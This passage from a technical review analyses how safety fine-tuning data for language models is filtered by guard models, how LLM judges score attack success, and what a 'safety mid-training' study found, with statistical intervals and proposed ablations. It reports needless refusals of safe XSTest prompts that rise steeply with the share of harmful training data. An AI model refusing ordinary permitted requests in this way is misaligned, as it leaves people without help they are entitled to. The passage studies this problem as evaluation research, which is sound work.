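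Another limitation of the pairing is that each judge scores only its own test set, so no response has scores from both. Running both judges on both sets would take little extra work and would show how often they disagree. *SSP-Bench* (2026) did something similar, scoring every safety response with both gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and Llama Guard 4.

Two judges can agree and both be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found harmful requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but consistently disagreed with people. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) recommends against using the same models to create reference labels and to check them. Mazeika and colleagues similarly argued for using judges that the developer has not used during training. They also proposed first testing each judge on difficult cases, including responses that refuse and then comply.

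Some evidence suggests that overlap does little harm. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested four models with a panel of judges that included a model from the same company as the tested models, then replaced that judge with one from DeepSeek. The share of responses judged safe changed by at most two percentage points, which could have been chance. The experiment addresses whether judges score related models more favourably, a risk that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes as a conflict of interest. It doesn't address a probably more serious problem, which is that the guard has already removed from the training data every failure it can detect.

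In its SFT experiments, *Safety Mid-Training* used Qwen3-32B as the filter and a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge. Three other language models agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on about 98% of 500 responses. This is reassuring, but Wan and colleagues' results show that high agreement is weaker evidence when most responses are safe. A few hundred human labels would be a better check, especially on responses that the filter would have passed.

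### What an average hides

After SFT on an equal mix of safety and general data, the mid-trained 4-billion-parameter model had an average ASR of 5.5% across seven tests. Its ASR was 0.7% on AdvBench and 16% on Do-Not-Answer. The average combines two definitions of failure, which explains part of this gap. GPT-4.1-mini counted a HarmBench response as a failure only if it gave harmful help, but it counted any substantive answer to a Do-Not-Answer question as a failure.

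Failures in small categories are even easier to miss in an overall score. If only ten of a test's 1,000 prompts concern self-harm, failing five of them adds just half a percentage point to a model's overall ASR. Harmless prompts can also lower the overall unsafe share, because most models answer them safely. WildGuardTest contains many such prompts. If half the prompts in a test are harmless and never draw an unsafe answer, an overall unsafe share of 6% means that 12% of the answers to harmful prompts were unsafe.

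Scores for a category also rest on few prompts, so they need a margin of error. Suppose a model fails on 6 of 100 prompts. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true failure rate. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of prompts and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

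Here $\hat p = 0.06$ and $n = 100$, which gives $(0.0792 \pm 0.0504)/1.0384$, or about 2.8% to 12.5%. The true rate could plausibly be less than half the measured rate or twice as high. The formula also works when there are no failures, where simpler formulas give a range of zero width; for 100 prompts, its upper limit is then 3.7%.

The unsafe share in NVIDIA's recipe fell from 12% to 6%. These are the intervals for such a change in tests of two sizes:

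| Prompts | 12% unsafe | 6% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0% to 19.8% | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% to 14.2% | 4.7% to 7.6% |

The intervals overlap a good deal with 100 prompts but are clearly separate with 1,000. A developer who tests both versions on the same prompts can learn more from a small test by looking only at the prompts where the result changed. If the responses to six prompts changed from unsafe to safe and none changed the other way, a result that one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

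The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of test prompts, not for the judge's errors, which can be just as large. If HarmBench's classifier made errors at the rates Wan and colleagues measured, a reported ASR of 6% would mean a true rate of about 10%. With Llama Guard 3's error rates, it would mean about 4%.

Detecting rare failures takes repeated attempts at each prompt as well as many prompts. Most tests collect one response per prompt, but a real attacker can ask again. If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tries. *Mood Matters* therefore counts a prompt as a failure if any of ten responses is harmful. This also gives the judge ten chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses would flag 18% of prompts even if every response was safe, so people should check the flagged responses.

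### Experiments that would isolate the filter

Better tests would still not show how much of a model's safety comes from the guard filter. That requires training several copies of the same model on responses from the same teacher to the same prompts, changing only the filter:

| Training data | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| All responses, no filter | How safe the teacher's responses make the model on their own |
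| Random removal of as many responses as one guard rejects | Whether having less data matters |
| Responses that pass one guard | What the guard adds |
| Responses that pass two guards | Whether the second guard catches different errors |
| Responses that pass human review | How much better a filter could be |

The judge should be a guard that played no part in the filtering, and people should check a sample. The developer should also measure refusals of harmless prompts, since each guard may remove helpful answers on sensitive subjects.

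None of the NVIDIA reports on Nano, Super and Ultra includes this comparison. Neither does *Safety Mid-Training* or *WildTeaming at Scale*, which tested leaving out kinds of prompt but not leaving out a response filter. The closest evidence comes from experiments on reasoning traces. Wang, Tu and colleagues chose examples by GPT-4o's scores, and Zhang, Loye and colleagues removed traces with weak vacillation. Both filters made R1-7B safer, but they checked more than whether a response was harmful. The results therefore suggest that filtering can help, but not that filtering with an ordinary guard does.

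The effect of a guard could be small and hard to measure. If filtering lowered the ASR from 5% to 4%, a developer would need roughly 6,700 test prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer with a paired comparison. Results also vary between training runs, so the developer would need to train each version several times. This is practical for a small model, since one SFT run of the 4-billion-parameter model in *Safety Mid-Training* took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

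### Safety data placed before fine-tuning

*Safety Mid-Training*, from October 2026, tested whether safety data works better before SFT than during it. The researchers collected about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them harmful. For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document on the facts, limits and likely consequences of the request, then a reasoning trace and an answer. A judge model checked these for accuracy, coherence and consistency with a reference answer. The accepted texts, about 200 million tokens, became the mid-training data.

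To separate the stage from the data, the researchers used the same traces and answers, without the documents, in different ways on the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average ASR | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT with traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 68.1% |
| SFT on the mid-training data | 22.8% | 68.9% |
| Mid-training on the same data | 7.5% | 74.7% |
| Mid-training, then SFT | 5.4% | 74.6% |

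The ASR was three times as high when the same data was used for SFT instead of mid-training. Both versions started from the same base model, so the two "stages" differed mainly in training method. Mid-training computed the loss on the prompts as well as the responses and packed several examples together, while the paper's usual SFT method trains only on the responses. The researchers did not test which difference mattered.

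The standard SFT model is also a weak comparison. Fine-tuning the base model on traces it wrote itself gave an ASR of 10.8%, so mid-training roughly halved the ASR of the better SFT model. But on-policy traces tied with Sonnet's on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and were slightly worse on the 8-billion-parameter one.

Mid-training's clearest benefit was that the model stayed safer after later training. When SFT contained no safety data, the mid-trained 4-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 7.6%, compared with 13.6% for the base model fine-tuned on its own traces and 29.1% for the base model fine-tuned on Sonnet's. Someone who fine-tunes a released model for customer service may include no safety examples, so this durability could matter more than a slightly lower ASR at release.

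Mid-training did not remove the need for harmless prompts. The total amount of data stayed the same in this experiment, and the ASR averages HarmBench, AdvBench and WildJailbreak:

| Harmful share of prompts | ASR | XSTest safe prompts refused | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2% |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8% |
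| 100% | 0% | 88.0% | 45.0% |

Raising the share of harmful prompts from 25% to 50% doubled needless refusals without lowering the attack success rate (ASR). Even at 25%, the model refused almost one in ten of XSTest's safe prompts. The researchers measured this only before SFT, so a later training stage with good examples of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones might reduce the refusals.

These results suggest that developers who make SFT data should keep the safety examples but not rely on them alone. Adding safety data to SFT lowered the mid-trained model's ASR from 7.6% to 5.5%, a smaller drop than in most of the other 4-billion-parameter models. The same dataset can therefore look weak or strong depending on what the model learned beforehand, so a developer comparing two SFT datasets should train the same starting model on both, with the same settings.
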